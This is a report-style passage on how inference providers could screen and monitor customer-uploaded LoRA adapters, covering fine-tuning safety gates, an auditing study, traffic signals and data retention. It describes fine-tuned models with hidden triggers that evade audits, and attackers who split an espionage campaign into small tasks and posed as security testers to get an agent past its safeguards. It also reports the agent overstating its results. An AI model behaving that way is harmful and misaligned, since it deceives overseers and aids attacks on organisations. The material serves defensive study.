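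The cycle can be short. Fireworks AI opened its shared training pool to DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) in late summer, then removed the model from shared inference on 25 September and from shared training on 2 November. The company promises at least two weeks' notice before it removes a model from shared inference. That is enough time to change a model name in a program, but it may not be enough to retrain and test an adapter. The removals didn't affect dedicated deployments, so a business that depended on its adapter had a good reason to pay for one.

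Meanwhile, shared capacity for training adapters has grown. Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training* describes a service that trains only LoRA adapters, on shared GPUs, and charges by the token. In September and October 2026, Fireworks AI added several large models to it, including GLM 5.3 and Muse Spark Open. A customer can therefore train an adapter there without renting a machine, even if she has to run it elsewhere.

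### Fewer customers, larger bills

Dedicated serving costs a light user far more than shared serving. Suppose the mailbox agent reads a million tokens a day and writes 100,000. In October 2026, Fireworks AI set prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its shared pool at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, so the agent would cost 42 cents a day, or about $13 a month. In 2023, Predibase estimated that running a small model on a dedicated rented machine cost about $900 a month. The comparison is rough, since GPU prices have changed and the models differ greatly in size. But a large model needs several bigger GPUs, so the true gap could be wider.

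Fireworks AI charges for dedicated deployments by the GPU-second and lets them scale down to zero when idle, so someone could rent a machine for an afternoon, run an agent and shut it down without a long contract. However, its sales material compares three plans and lists running one's own fine-tuned models only under the two that require a commitment, not under the shared plan.

The change has probably left these two companies with fewer adapter customers, each spending more, though neither publishes the numbers. Fireworks AI claims that more than 10,000 companies use its platform but doesn't say how many run adapters.

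This has some advantages for oversight. A customer must create a deployment before her adapter can run, and the provider can stop that deployment without interrupting anyone else. The provider also has a commercial reason to get to know a customer who spends thousands of dollars a month. But customers with small budgets, whom a provider is likely to know least about, can use Weights & Biases' pool or Cloudflare's free beta instead.

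### What a customer has to reveal

A developer opens an ordinary Fireworks AI account with an email address, which the system uses to generate the account's identifier. Each user on the account is also identified by an email address and has a role that sets what they may do. Large companies can connect their own sign-in systems, which gives Fireworks AI more confidence about who a user works for.

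The other companies' setup instructions mostly cover accounts and credentials. Cloudflare, for example, requires an access token with permission to edit its AI service. The instructions for uploading adapters list no checks of identity papers or company registration. Payment may reveal more about a customer, because a card or an invoice connects an account to a person or business, but Cloudflare doesn't charge for its adapter feature during the beta.

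Fireworks AI's preview of shared-pool adapters is different because customers have to ask for access. The company could use that step to find out who customers are and what their adapters do. It doesn't publish criteria for approval, and it may be using the requests only to manage capacity.

Even when a provider knows who an account holder is, the account holder may not have trained the adapter or be the one using it. In 2024, OpenPipe, a company that helped customers train models, was running those customers' adapters through Together AI. Together AI would have had to rely on OpenPipe to know who had trained each adapter and who was using it.

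Models on Fireworks AI are private by default, but a customer can list one in the public catalogue, where anyone with an account can deploy it. Fireworks AI's *firectl model load-lora*, a reference page for its command-line tool, also describes an option that makes a loaded adapter publicly available for inference. If a published adapter caused harm, Fireworks AI might have to trace one person who trained it, another who published it and a third who sent the requests. Together AI's beta avoided some of this difficulty by allowing adapters only on private deployments owned by the same account.

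### Terms of use

Fireworks AI's terms of service make the customer responsible for using the service lawfully. In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded a clause that allows use only by people who can form a binding contract, and only in compliance with the terms and "all applicable" laws. The clause doesn't distinguish between a person typing questions and a program making thousands of tool calls overnight. If the mailbox agent deleted somebody else's messages, the developer would be in breach, even though Fireworks AI's machines had generated the command.

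According to ConductAtlas's summary of the terms, Fireworks AI may also suspend or terminate an account with or without notice, and with or without cause. A summary is weaker evidence than the contract. If the summary is accurate, Fireworks AI can stop serving an agentic adapter by closing the customer's account, without a special rule about such adapters. That power doesn't oblige it to look for dangerous adapters or to act on a complaint.

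The same summary describes a ban on third parties using the service's outputs to train AI. This could affect agentic adapters, which are commonly trained on recorded runs of a stronger model, as Pan and colleagues did. A developer who collected such runs through Fireworks AI might break the terms before uploading anything. The company would have trouble detecting this from the adapter file, which doesn't record where the training data came from.

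A provider can enforce these terms only if it learns of a breach. Fireworks AI's default policy is not to store inference prompts or outputs after it answers a request.

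## Can a provider tell what an adapter does before serving it?

If a provider deletes prompts and outputs after answering each request, its best chance to learn what an adapter does is before the adapter goes live. At that point the provider has the adapter file, the matching base model, and machines that can run them together. In roughly increasing order of effort, it could look the file up in a list of known adapters, ask the customer where it came from, examine the weights, or run the adapter and watch what happens.

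### Lists, declarations and weights

A provider can compute a fingerprint of an uploaded adapter and compare it with a list of fingerprints of adapters already found harmful. This takes a fraction of a second and almost never raises a false alarm. It helps most after a provider removes an adapter, as hosts of image adapters have had to do, because somebody may upload the same file again.

Any edit to the file changes its fingerprint, and so does retraining the adapter on the same data. Comparing the corrections, $AB$, works slightly better because many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ have the same product, so the provider would catch a copy in which somebody had changed $A$ and $B$ but not their product. Neither method catches a harmful adapter that nobody has reported.

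A provider could also require customers to state who trained the adapter, on what data and for which scaffold. Honest answers would give the provider information it can't get from the file. But customers can lie, and one who found an adapter on Hugging Face may not know the answers. Microsoft, which scans some of the models it hosts, concedes that no scan can detect every malicious action, and advises organisations to rely above all on how much they trust a model's supplier. A declaration would at least give the provider someone to hold accountable, and a false one would be a clear reason to close the customer's account.

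The provider could also ask for the training data and check whether the adapter predicts the supplied examples better than the base model does, as it should if it learned from them. This would expose a completely unrelated dataset, but not one with the incriminating examples removed. Retraining the adapter on the supplied data to compare the results would take far more computation and still be inconclusive, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights.

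A provider can inspect an adapter's weights without relying on the customer's honesty or on test questions. It can measure which layers the adapter changes most, how large the changes are, and how closely they resemble those in adapters it has already tested. A strong resemblance might justify a closer look. However, these measurements don't directly show what an adapter does, and two adapters with opposite purposes could change the same layers by the same amount. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an automated auditor that had no tools for looking inside a model, and its best version missed more than two in five harmful models. They expect such tools to help but didn't test any.

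### Microsoft's gate on Azure

The closest existing practice to a behavioural test is at Microsoft, which lets customers fine-tune some of OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft uses LoRA for this, so the check that fine-tuned models must pass already covers adapters, though only those Microsoft has trained itself from a customer's data. Microsoft says it added the check to GPT-4 fine-tuning because customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and because it wanted to stop bad actors from removing them on purpose.

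According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as of November 2025 an automatic check looks for harmful content in the customer's data before training begins. It covers four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity in any of them, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

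After training, a second check simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of content in its answers. If the model produces harmful content at more than an "acceptable rate", the customer can't deploy it. Microsoft again names the categories in its message to the customer, and doesn't charge for the training run. The service stores only whether the model is deployable. When a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft also evaluates the saved version for safety before making it deployable.

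Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds. For its safety evaluations in general, it defines a defect rate as the share of test cases whose output exceeds a chosen severity, and the gate presumably compares a similar figure with a fixed limit. Customers can't change the limit, and the description mentions no exemptions. Microsoft is less strict with ordinary traffic, where it filters prompts and answers at medium severity by default but lets customers configure the filters.

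Microsoft's fine-tuning service may now include models that the gate doesn't cover. The gate's description names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft has extended training on the first two for existing customers, and expected to be the only company offering it from April 2026. It has also added open-weight models to the service, including Qwen3 32B, which the description doesn't mention. Pan and colleagues used an adapter to make that model much better at command-line work.

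### OpenAI's gate, and a dataset that stopped passing

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests fine-tuned models. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model from deployment if too many of its answers fail in any one. Most cover the same subjects as Microsoft's four categories in finer detail, with separate entries for hate and threatening hate, for example. Others cover sensitive data, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies.

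None of the 13 covers what a model does with tools. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice or instructions for committing illicit acts, such as how to shoplift. A model that explained how to break into a mailbox would probably fail, but one that used a mailbox tool to quietly delete a stranger's messages might pass all 13, because its output would be a few correctly formatted function calls.

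The gate has also given different results for the same data. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed, although the same dataset had passed before with the same random seed and settings. The dataset was mildly agentic, pairing questions about analysing data with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that the developer might have to wait a day or two before retrying. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, developers complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training files without a useful explanation, and one described having the same dataset blocked a month after preparing it.

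These complaints can't show how often such errors happen, because people who pass without trouble don't start threads. They do show that a business can lose a working product to an error caused by somebody else's change to a test. A provider that screens adapters would need to record which version of the test each adapter passed, and decide whether a new version applies to adapters already in use.

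Some of the variation comes from the models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety scores for 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models were repeatable when only minor things changed, such as the random seed or the randomness in the model's answers. It found that fine-tuning made the scores less consistent. An adapter close to a threshold might therefore pass a test one day and fail it the next, with no change to the file or the test.

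OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Some of these customers will presumably move to open-weight models and adapters. None of the providers that accept uploaded adapters documents a comparable test.

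### Testing without the training data

A provider that accepts finished adapters never sees the data, so it could use only the second half of these gates. Egler and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much the provider loses by not seeing the data.

The study tested eight fine-tuned models that researchers had made harmful in ways that ordinary checks miss, and five harmless ones. All were versions of OpenAI's GPT models. The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the training data, questioning the model before and after fine-tuning, running a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and writing code. It could investigate for any length of time before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The study repeated each audit 20 times and set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of audits of harmless models raised an alarm.

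| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

A provider of uploaded adapters has only the tools in the first two rows. The training data alone did little better than the standard requests, but the auditor could learn from it how to phrase requests. Several of the models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form, such as a code learned in training. With examples of the code, the auditor could work it out and write harmful requests in it. Without them, the auditor asked in ordinary language and the model refused.

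The percentages are rough because each comparison used only 100 audits of five harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm. Egler and colleagues also picked attacks that are hard to detect, and a provider would do better at catching someone who had simply trained a model not to refuse.

When a second auditor reviewed ten separate investigations, each using only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, against 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Combining audits might also improve a test without training data, but nobody has shown this, and all ten investigations could make the same mistake.

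### A test for agentic adapters

A provider could test each adapter before deployment, as Microsoft and OpenAI do with fine-tuned models, but with tool-use tasks instead of conversations. It would run the base model on the same tasks with and without the adapter, using the same tools and scaffold, and compare the results. Both runs would take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where nothing the model does has outside effects.

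For the mailbox adapter, the sandbox might contain a made-up mailbox with a few hundred messages. Most tasks would be ordinary, such as finding an invoice or answering a question from an old thread. Some would be jobs a careful model should refuse, such as deleting messages that belong to somebody else. The provider would compare how many ordinary tasks each version completes, how many steps it takes, and how often it refuses the jobs it should.

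The number of steps is the hardest measure to interpret. A better agent may finish sooner, but it may also keep going where the base model would have stopped, as the adapter trained at Apple did after failed calls. The provider would therefore need to separate successful runs from failed ones. Fewer steps in successful runs suggest skill, while more steps in failed runs suggest persistence, which matters if the model should have abandoned the task.

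The cost depends mostly on how much text the model reads. Suppose a run has 30 steps, and at each step the model reads an average of 10,000 tokens of history and writes 500. That makes 300,000 tokens read and 15,000 written. At the October 2026 prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Fireworks AI's shared pool, $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, one run costs about 11 cents. A test with 100 tasks and three runs of each costs about $32 per adapter. Running the same test on the base model costs about the same, but the provider needs to do it only once for each base model and scaffold.

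These are retail prices, so the provider's own costs would be lower, although the sandboxes would add something. Egler and colleagues' simplest audits with training data cost about $1 each and took 24 turns, while the fine-tuning cost an average of $120. An open-weight adapter can be much cheaper to make, so the test could easily cost more than the training. The test would also cost about as much as the mailbox agent brings in over two and a half months on the shared pool. Testing 10,000 uploads would cost around $324,000.

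A shorter test, with one run of each of 20 tasks, would cost about $2 per adapter but would be less sensitive. An improvement of 28 percentage points, as in Pan and colleagues' study, is more than five times the typical chance variation in the difference between the two scores when each of 100 tasks is run once, and about two and a half times when only 20 tasks are used. An improvement of 4 points, like the one Laskar and colleagues found on their hardest dataset, would be too small for either test to distinguish from chance. A sensible provider might start with the short test and give the long one only to adapters that show a large change.

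The provider also has to choose a scaffold for the test, because the customer's own is on the customer's machine. *ReTerm*'s trained model improved under all four scaffolds tested, which suggests that a provider would often notice a strong adapter with whatever scaffold it had. But Laskar and colleagues found that adapters trained on one dataset of tool calls made models worse on another. A capable adapter could therefore look harmless, or even broken, because the test presented its tools in an unfamiliar format.

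The provider could run two or three common scaffolds and use the best score, at two or three times the cost. It could also ask the customer for her tool list and model instructions, and build the test around them. An honest customer would have a reason to cooperate, since an unsuitable test might delay her adapter. Either way, the result is a minimum, because the adapter may do more with the program its owner wrote for it.

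### How many alarms would be right

Harmful adapters are presumably rare among uploads, which limits what any test can achieve. Nobody has published figures for them, but suppose customers upload 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that a test detects 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest.

The test finds 9 of the 10. It also flags 2% of 9,990, or about 200 harmless adapters. Of the 209 alarms, 9 are right, which is about 4%. In general, if $p$ is the share of uploads that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

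$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is this small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of flagged uploads that are harmful to only about 5%, while cutting false alarms to 0.2% would raise it to about 31%. A tenfold increase in harmful uploads, to 100 in 10,000, would also raise it to about 31%.

At the rates Egler and colleagues measured for the standard harmful requests alone, the provider would find about 2 of the 10 harmful adapters and raise 100 false alarms. Those rates are far from 90% and come from different models and kinds of harm, but they are the closest measurements to what a provider without training data could do.

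Whether 4% is too low depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If it blocks every flagged adapter, it turns away about 22 innocent customers for each guilty one. Having a person spend half an hour on each of the 209 alarms would take about 105 hours, which a company with 10,000 uploads could manage.

The calculation also assumes that a harmful adapter gets one attempt. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of passing, someone who submitted ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a gate like Microsoft's, which lists the failed categories and doesn't charge for rejected jobs, gives useful feedback to anyone who wants to try again. Honest developers need that feedback to fix their adapters, so a provider could keep explaining rejections and count the failures on each account.

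### Agency is an ordinary product feature

The main objection to checking adapters before serving them is that there may be nothing suspicious to find. Customers fine-tune models to use tools because tools are useful, and the companies selling fine-tuning encourage it. The ten examples that OpenAI's guide uses to show the format for training data all teach a model to call a weather function. Microsoft reports growing demand for fine-tuning that helps agents call the right tools at the right time, and cites Docusign, which fine-tuned models for its document-management system and cut its cost per document by more than half.

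A screen for agency would flag customers like these. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 hypothetical uploads improved tool use, including all 10 harmful ones. A perfect detector of agency would flag 2,000 uploads, of which 0.5% would be harmful. That is worse than the 4% from the earlier test, even though this detector makes no mistakes in identifying agency.

A screen for harm avoids this but needs a definition of harm. The existing gates define it by content, which works fairly well for text because a judge can read an answer and decide whether it contains a threat. A tool call is harder to judge. Deleting 500 messages, for example, is sabotage unless the mailbox's owner asked for it. The provider can't tell from the adapter whether she did, and often can't tell from the request either.

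The provider could define harm by limits that hold across most tasks. In the sandbox, it could plant a password that the task doesn't call for, or an instruction to stop halfway through, and see whether the adapter makes the model more likely to use the password or ignore the instruction. These tests would measure something closer to what people fear from agents. They would still flag some legitimate work, since a security company that tests its clients' defences wants a model that uses passwords it finds. OpenAI has met a similar problem in biology, and its *Safety checks* directs customers who need less restricted access for beneficial work to a special programme.

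The best reply to the objection is that the provider could use screening results to decide how closely to watch each adapter once it is running, and not only whether to ban it.

| Adapter compared with its base model | Possible explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Completes more tasks, refuses as often | An ordinary agentic adapter | Serve it and record which accounts use it |
| Completes more tasks, refuses less | More capable and less restrained | Ask what it is for; keep fuller records |
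| Completes no more tasks, refuses less | Lost safeguards, perhaps by accident | Tell the customer; filter its outputs |
| Breaks a stated limit in the sandbox | Harmful, or specialised work | Hold it until a person has reviewed it |
| Shows no difference | No effect on these tasks, or a test that missed it | Serve it on ordinary terms |

OpenAI already uses similar graduated responses, though it bases them on the requests it receives rather than on a test beforehand. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. For individual users, OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs more checks, or block the user if it is confident of a violation. A provider that runs customers' adapters could use the same steps and choose where each customer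 starts based on the screening result.

With tiers, a customer whose adapter is wrongly flagged loses some privacy or faces some delay, but she keeps her product. This makes a test that is right 4% of the time much easier to justify. But tiers work only if the provider can watch more closely when it wants to. A provider with a default of zero data retention would have to make an exception for flagged adapters and tell those customers. Some would reasonably object that they had lost their privacy because their adapter worked well, and others would leave.

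### Behaviour that appears only under some conditions

The last row of the table is the weak point. An adapter can make a model behave normally in nearly every situation but differently in one, and a test that doesn't create that situation won't detect the difference.

One of the fine-tuned models that Egler and colleagues audited gave harmful answers to 84% of the standard requests when the conversation opened with a particular set of instructions, and to 10% with ordinary instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0% even with the particular instructions. A second model's rate rose from under 1% to 31% when the instructions changed in the same way. A third model was fine-tuned only on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. In one audit, it gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the standard requests, slightly less than the 5.3% before fine-tuning.

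Such a condition can take more forms in an agent, because an agent reads so much that its owner didn't write. It could depend on whether a tool is available, what a file contains, or how far the task has progressed. A sandbox also differs from real use in ways that a model might detect. The provider can vary the names, dates and contents of its test tasks, keep some of them secret, and repeat the tests from time to time, so that they are less likely to miss the condition by chance. These steps don't cover every case, so the provider still needs a way to notice trouble after deployment.

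Fine-tuning can produce conditional behaviour by accident. Egler and colleagues' auditor found that a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a well-known harmless dataset, would answer a harmful request written in a simple code, although the original model had decoded the request and refused it. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get a harmful answer out of a harmless model. So a provider that searches harder for hidden conditions will also find more accidental ones, and its false-alarm rate will rise with its detection rate.

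The problem is worse when one task uses several adapters. When an agent switches adapters as it works, as in *SLAaaT*, each adapter's input includes a history partly generated by the others. A customer with 100 adapters on one deployment has 4,950 possible pairs. Testing every pair at $32 a test would cost about $158,000, so in practice a provider would test adapters separately and miss any behavior that appears only when they are combined.

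### Adapters generated on demand

All of these methods assume that a customer uploads an adapter and then uses it for a while, but adapters can change faster than that. A reinforcement learning job like those Weights & Biases runs for customers would produce 144 versions a day if it saved one every ten minutes, and running the full test on each would cost about $4,700 a day for a single customer.

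A provider could reasonably skip testing most versions of an adapter. Early versions run mainly on practice tasks, so the provider could test only the version the customer makes live, and test again when the customer replaces it. Weights & Biases already tracks which version is live, so it would know when to test. This approach would fail if a customer used versions still in training for real work, and the provider would have to look at the customer's traffic to find out.

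An adapter may also come from a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another one. It can generate an adapter from a short description of a task in one pass, with no training run. An agent could in principle request a new adapter for each job and discard it afterwards. Every file would be new, so a list of fingerprints would be useless, and there would be no adapter-specific training data to declare. A half-hour test would make little sense for a file that took a second to make and would be used for one request.

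If the provider ran the hypernetwork itself, it could screen that instead, by requesting adapters for a wide range of tasks, including some it would want refused, and testing a sample. It could also filter the task descriptions, which are in plain language. If the customer ran the hypernetwork, the provider would see only a stream of small uploads from one account. It could limit how many new adapters an account may load in a day, or keep new ones on a lower tier until they had been used for some time. Cloudflare allows only 100 adapters per account, though a customer who can delete old adapters could keep adding new ones.

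## What can a provider learn from the traffic?

Screening can miss behaviour that appears only in real use. To catch it, a provider has to look at the requests an adapter receives and the responses it produces. An agent generates many of both, because its scaffold sends a new request at every step.

### One exchange

Suppose the developer asks her mailbox agent to clear out old newsletters. Her scaffold sends the provider her access key, the adapter's name, the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. After running the model's first tool call, a search, the scaffold sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds the call and its results. By the fourteenth request, the prompt contains thirteen earlier calls and everything they returned.

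The repetition costs her money but makes oversight easier. A provider that examines only the current request and then deletes it can still read the whole run up to that point, unless the scaffold has shortened the history.

For each request, the provider could keep a record like this invented one:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Received | 12 November 2026, 02:14:09 |
| Account and key | 4471, key 2 |
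| Adapter | mailbox-helper, file fingerprint 9c1f…e2 |
| Base model | Qwen3 14B |
| Run and request | Run 88213, request 14 |
| Time since previous response | 0.8 seconds |
| Tokens read and written | 11,240 and 62 |
| Tools described | search_mail, open_message, delete_message |
| Latest result received | search_mail: 37 messages |
| Tool call generated | delete_message: 37 messages |
| Text kept | None |

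The run number is the only field the provider has to work out, which it can do by noticing that this prompt begins with the text of an earlier one.

The record shows 37 deletion calls from the model, but not whether any messages were deleted. The scaffold might have held a call for the developer's approval, or blocked it. The next request would normally include the outcome, but her program writes that text and could report a deletion that never happened. She also writes the tool descriptions, so "delete_message" might only move messages to another folder. And if the scaffold copied every opened message to a server abroad and left this out of the model's input, the provider would receive no information about it.

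Chan and colleagues point out that a tool's provider knows only about its own service, so the company that runs the mailbox would see 37 deletions but not the instructions behind them. They suggest attaching an identifier to an agent's requests, for example in a header, which would let the mail company and the inference provider match their records. The inference provider could issue the identifier, but the developer's scaffold makes the request to the mail company and could leave the identifier out.

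The account holder isn't always the person responsible for the traffic. The account might belong to a reseller whose customers write the prompts, or somebody may have stolen the key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole a business's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who looked only at the account name would have identified that business instead of the attackers.

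### Signs of an agent at work

A provider can often tell that a program is driving the model, even from records without text. But ordinary products leave the same traces.

| Sign in the traffic | Ordinary use that looks the same |
|---|---|
| Prompts include tool descriptions | A shop's chatbot that looks up orders |
| Each request depends on the last result, for dozens of steps | A programmer working with a coding assistant |
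| Requests continue for hours without a human pause | An overnight job that summarises documents |
| One account runs many sessions at once | A reseller, or a business with many users |
| The model reads far more than it writes | Sorting invoices or searching contracts |

Tool descriptions are the clearest sign of agentic use, but an adapter trained on one fixed set of tools may work without them, because the model has already learned what the tools do.

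Timing is better evidence that nobody is reviewing an agent's calls than that somebody is. If a scaffold returns every result within a second for 200 steps, nobody is reading the calls before they run. A gap of a minute is much weaker evidence of review, since a person might be considering the call or the tool might be slow.

Combining the signs narrows the possible explanations. The overnight summarising job runs without pauses, but its requests don't depend on one another because each document is separate. The coding assistant's requests do depend on one another, but the programmer stops to read and type. A long chain of dependent requests at machine speed very probably comes from an agent working alone. Because each request names its adapter, the provider can also look for this pattern across accounts. If dozens of unrelated customers start producing such chains after switching to the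 same adapter, the adapter is the likely cause.

None of this shows that the agent is doing harm, because a security company's authorised test of a client's network could match a real attack on every row of the table.

### An espionage campaign found in the traffic

The best-documented case of monitoring catching an agent comes from a model developer, Anthropic. It reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in mid-September 2025 it detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

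The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, which got the model to take part.

Splitting up the work removes the advantage a provider gets from repeated histories. The prompt for a password test contains the history of that test and nothing about the campaign, so it would look like a routine technical task to a filter that checks one request at a time.

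Anthropic says that the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. From the tempo, volume and pattern of activity, the company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

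A provider could measure most of that without storing any text. But an authorised security test might have the same tempo, so Anthropic presumably had to read prompts and outputs to find out what the group was doing and whom to warn.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic gives no date for the first intrusion, so it is unclear how long the attackers were active before the investigation began.

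Monitoring as slow as the ten-day GTG-1002 investigation could shorten a campaign, but it would often be too slow to protect the first victims. In a later case that Anthropic describes, an attacker went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The investigators also couldn't trust everything Claude reported in the traffic. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed that credentials worked when they didn't. Counting every success it reported would have led investigators to overestimate the damage.

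Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Its September 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. These findings come from Anthropic itself, and nobody can count the attackers it missed. They are still good evidence that a company in Anthropic's position can find agents doing serious harm, at least when it looks across many requests and has people to investigate.

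### What to record, and for how long

Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring, which checks activity as it happens without requiring storage, from activity logs, which people use afterwards to work out what happened and who was responsible. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as a cap on usage or a ban on certain tools. It can also pause an action until the user confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. An inference provider can pause an agent by withholding the next response.

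Chan and colleagues suggest logging when an agent uses a tool and what the tool returns, and possibly keeping separate records of its reasoning and its use of memory. Logs could also cover changes to the agent, including updates to its weights. Logging these updates matters for adapters because a customer can replace an adapter's file while keeping its name. An inference provider is well placed to record tool calls and weights, but it sees the agent's stored notes only when a prompt includes them.

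Records of an agent's activity can range from summaries or samples to a full log of everything it does. Chan and colleagues would record more detail where the risk is higher, so an agent that trades shares might need fuller records than one that books restaurants. More detailed records help investigators but cost more to analyse and expose more private information.

They don't propose a fixed retention period for logs. Some harms take months to appear, and a user can stop one agent and start another with the same memory and instructions. Logs might therefore have to be kept after the agent they describe has stopped, and an investigator might have to combine logs from several agents.

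Storage costs wouldn't prevent this. If the mailbox agent reads a million tokens a day, at about four characters each, the full text is roughly 4 MB a day, or 120 MB over 30 days. Much of that is repeated history that the provider could discard. A provider that deletes everything immediately does so mainly to protect confidentiality.

### What providers keep now

Much automated checking still looks at one request at a time. Microsoft's default filters on Azure, for example, look for the same four kinds of content as its fine-tuning check, along with copyrighted material and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. None of these categories covers whether an agent had permission for the tool call it just made.

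Anthropic decided that this wasn't enough for its most capable models. Since June 2026, it has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, including for business customers that previously had zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only when a classifier can look at many requests together.

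AWS applies a similar rule on Bedrock, but only to particular models. As of November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, meant to keep AWS staff from seeing customers' data. AWS may run automated checks for violations of its terms or a model developer's terms. It may email a customer to ask about a possible violation, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

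The exceptions cover most OpenAI models and the newest Claude models. For the OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, it keeps all traffic, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the model's developer requires human review, but AWS doesn't pass the text on to the developer. This has changed since June, when Fable 5 launched and AWS required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic.

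OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its own service. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours.

| Service and model | What the company keeps | For how long |
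|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most capable models, bought directly | All prompts and outputs | 30 days, longer if flagged or legally required |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | All prompts and outputs, unless AWS grants an exemption | Up to 30 days |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, unless AWS grants an exemption | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock | Exempt from the rule above | – |
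| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | – |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | Only images of suspected child abuse | Not stated |
| Fireworks AI, by default | Nothing | – |

The gpt-oss row matters most for adapters because it shows that AWS keeps fewer records for models that customers can adapt and run elsewhere. OpenAI made these models too, but anyone can download them, so OpenAI can't make a host keep records by threatening to withhold the models. The exemption might also reflect a judgement that they are less dangerous.

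It is also unclear whether AWS monitors models that customers import. Its import feature accepts Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, among others, and limits text models to 200 GB. A merged version of Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter command-line agent would be about 64 GB at 16 bits, so it should fit. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* tells customers to comply with the model's licence but doesn't mention abuse detection. Bedrock's general rules don't name imported models but are broad enough to cover them.

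AWS has been more specific elsewhere. The June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said AWS's classifiers might cover models fine-tuned within Bedrock, a sentence missing from the November version. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* says the same about customised versions of Amazon's Nova models on another AWS service. A customer who imports a merged agentic adapter can't tell from these rules whether anything checks the adapter's traffic.

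On Bedrock, AWS sets a minimum retention setting for each model, and a request fails with an error if the customer hasn't agreed to that setting. An adapter host could do the same for each adapter. If an adapter completed more tasks and refused less in screening, the host could run it only for accounts that accepted 30 days of records, and let everyone else keep zero retention.

### Why a host of open-weight models might not look

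Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse, and the team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case. A smaller host may have nobody to do this work. If it also deletes prompts after each response, whoever investigates an alarm can study only what the suspect does next.

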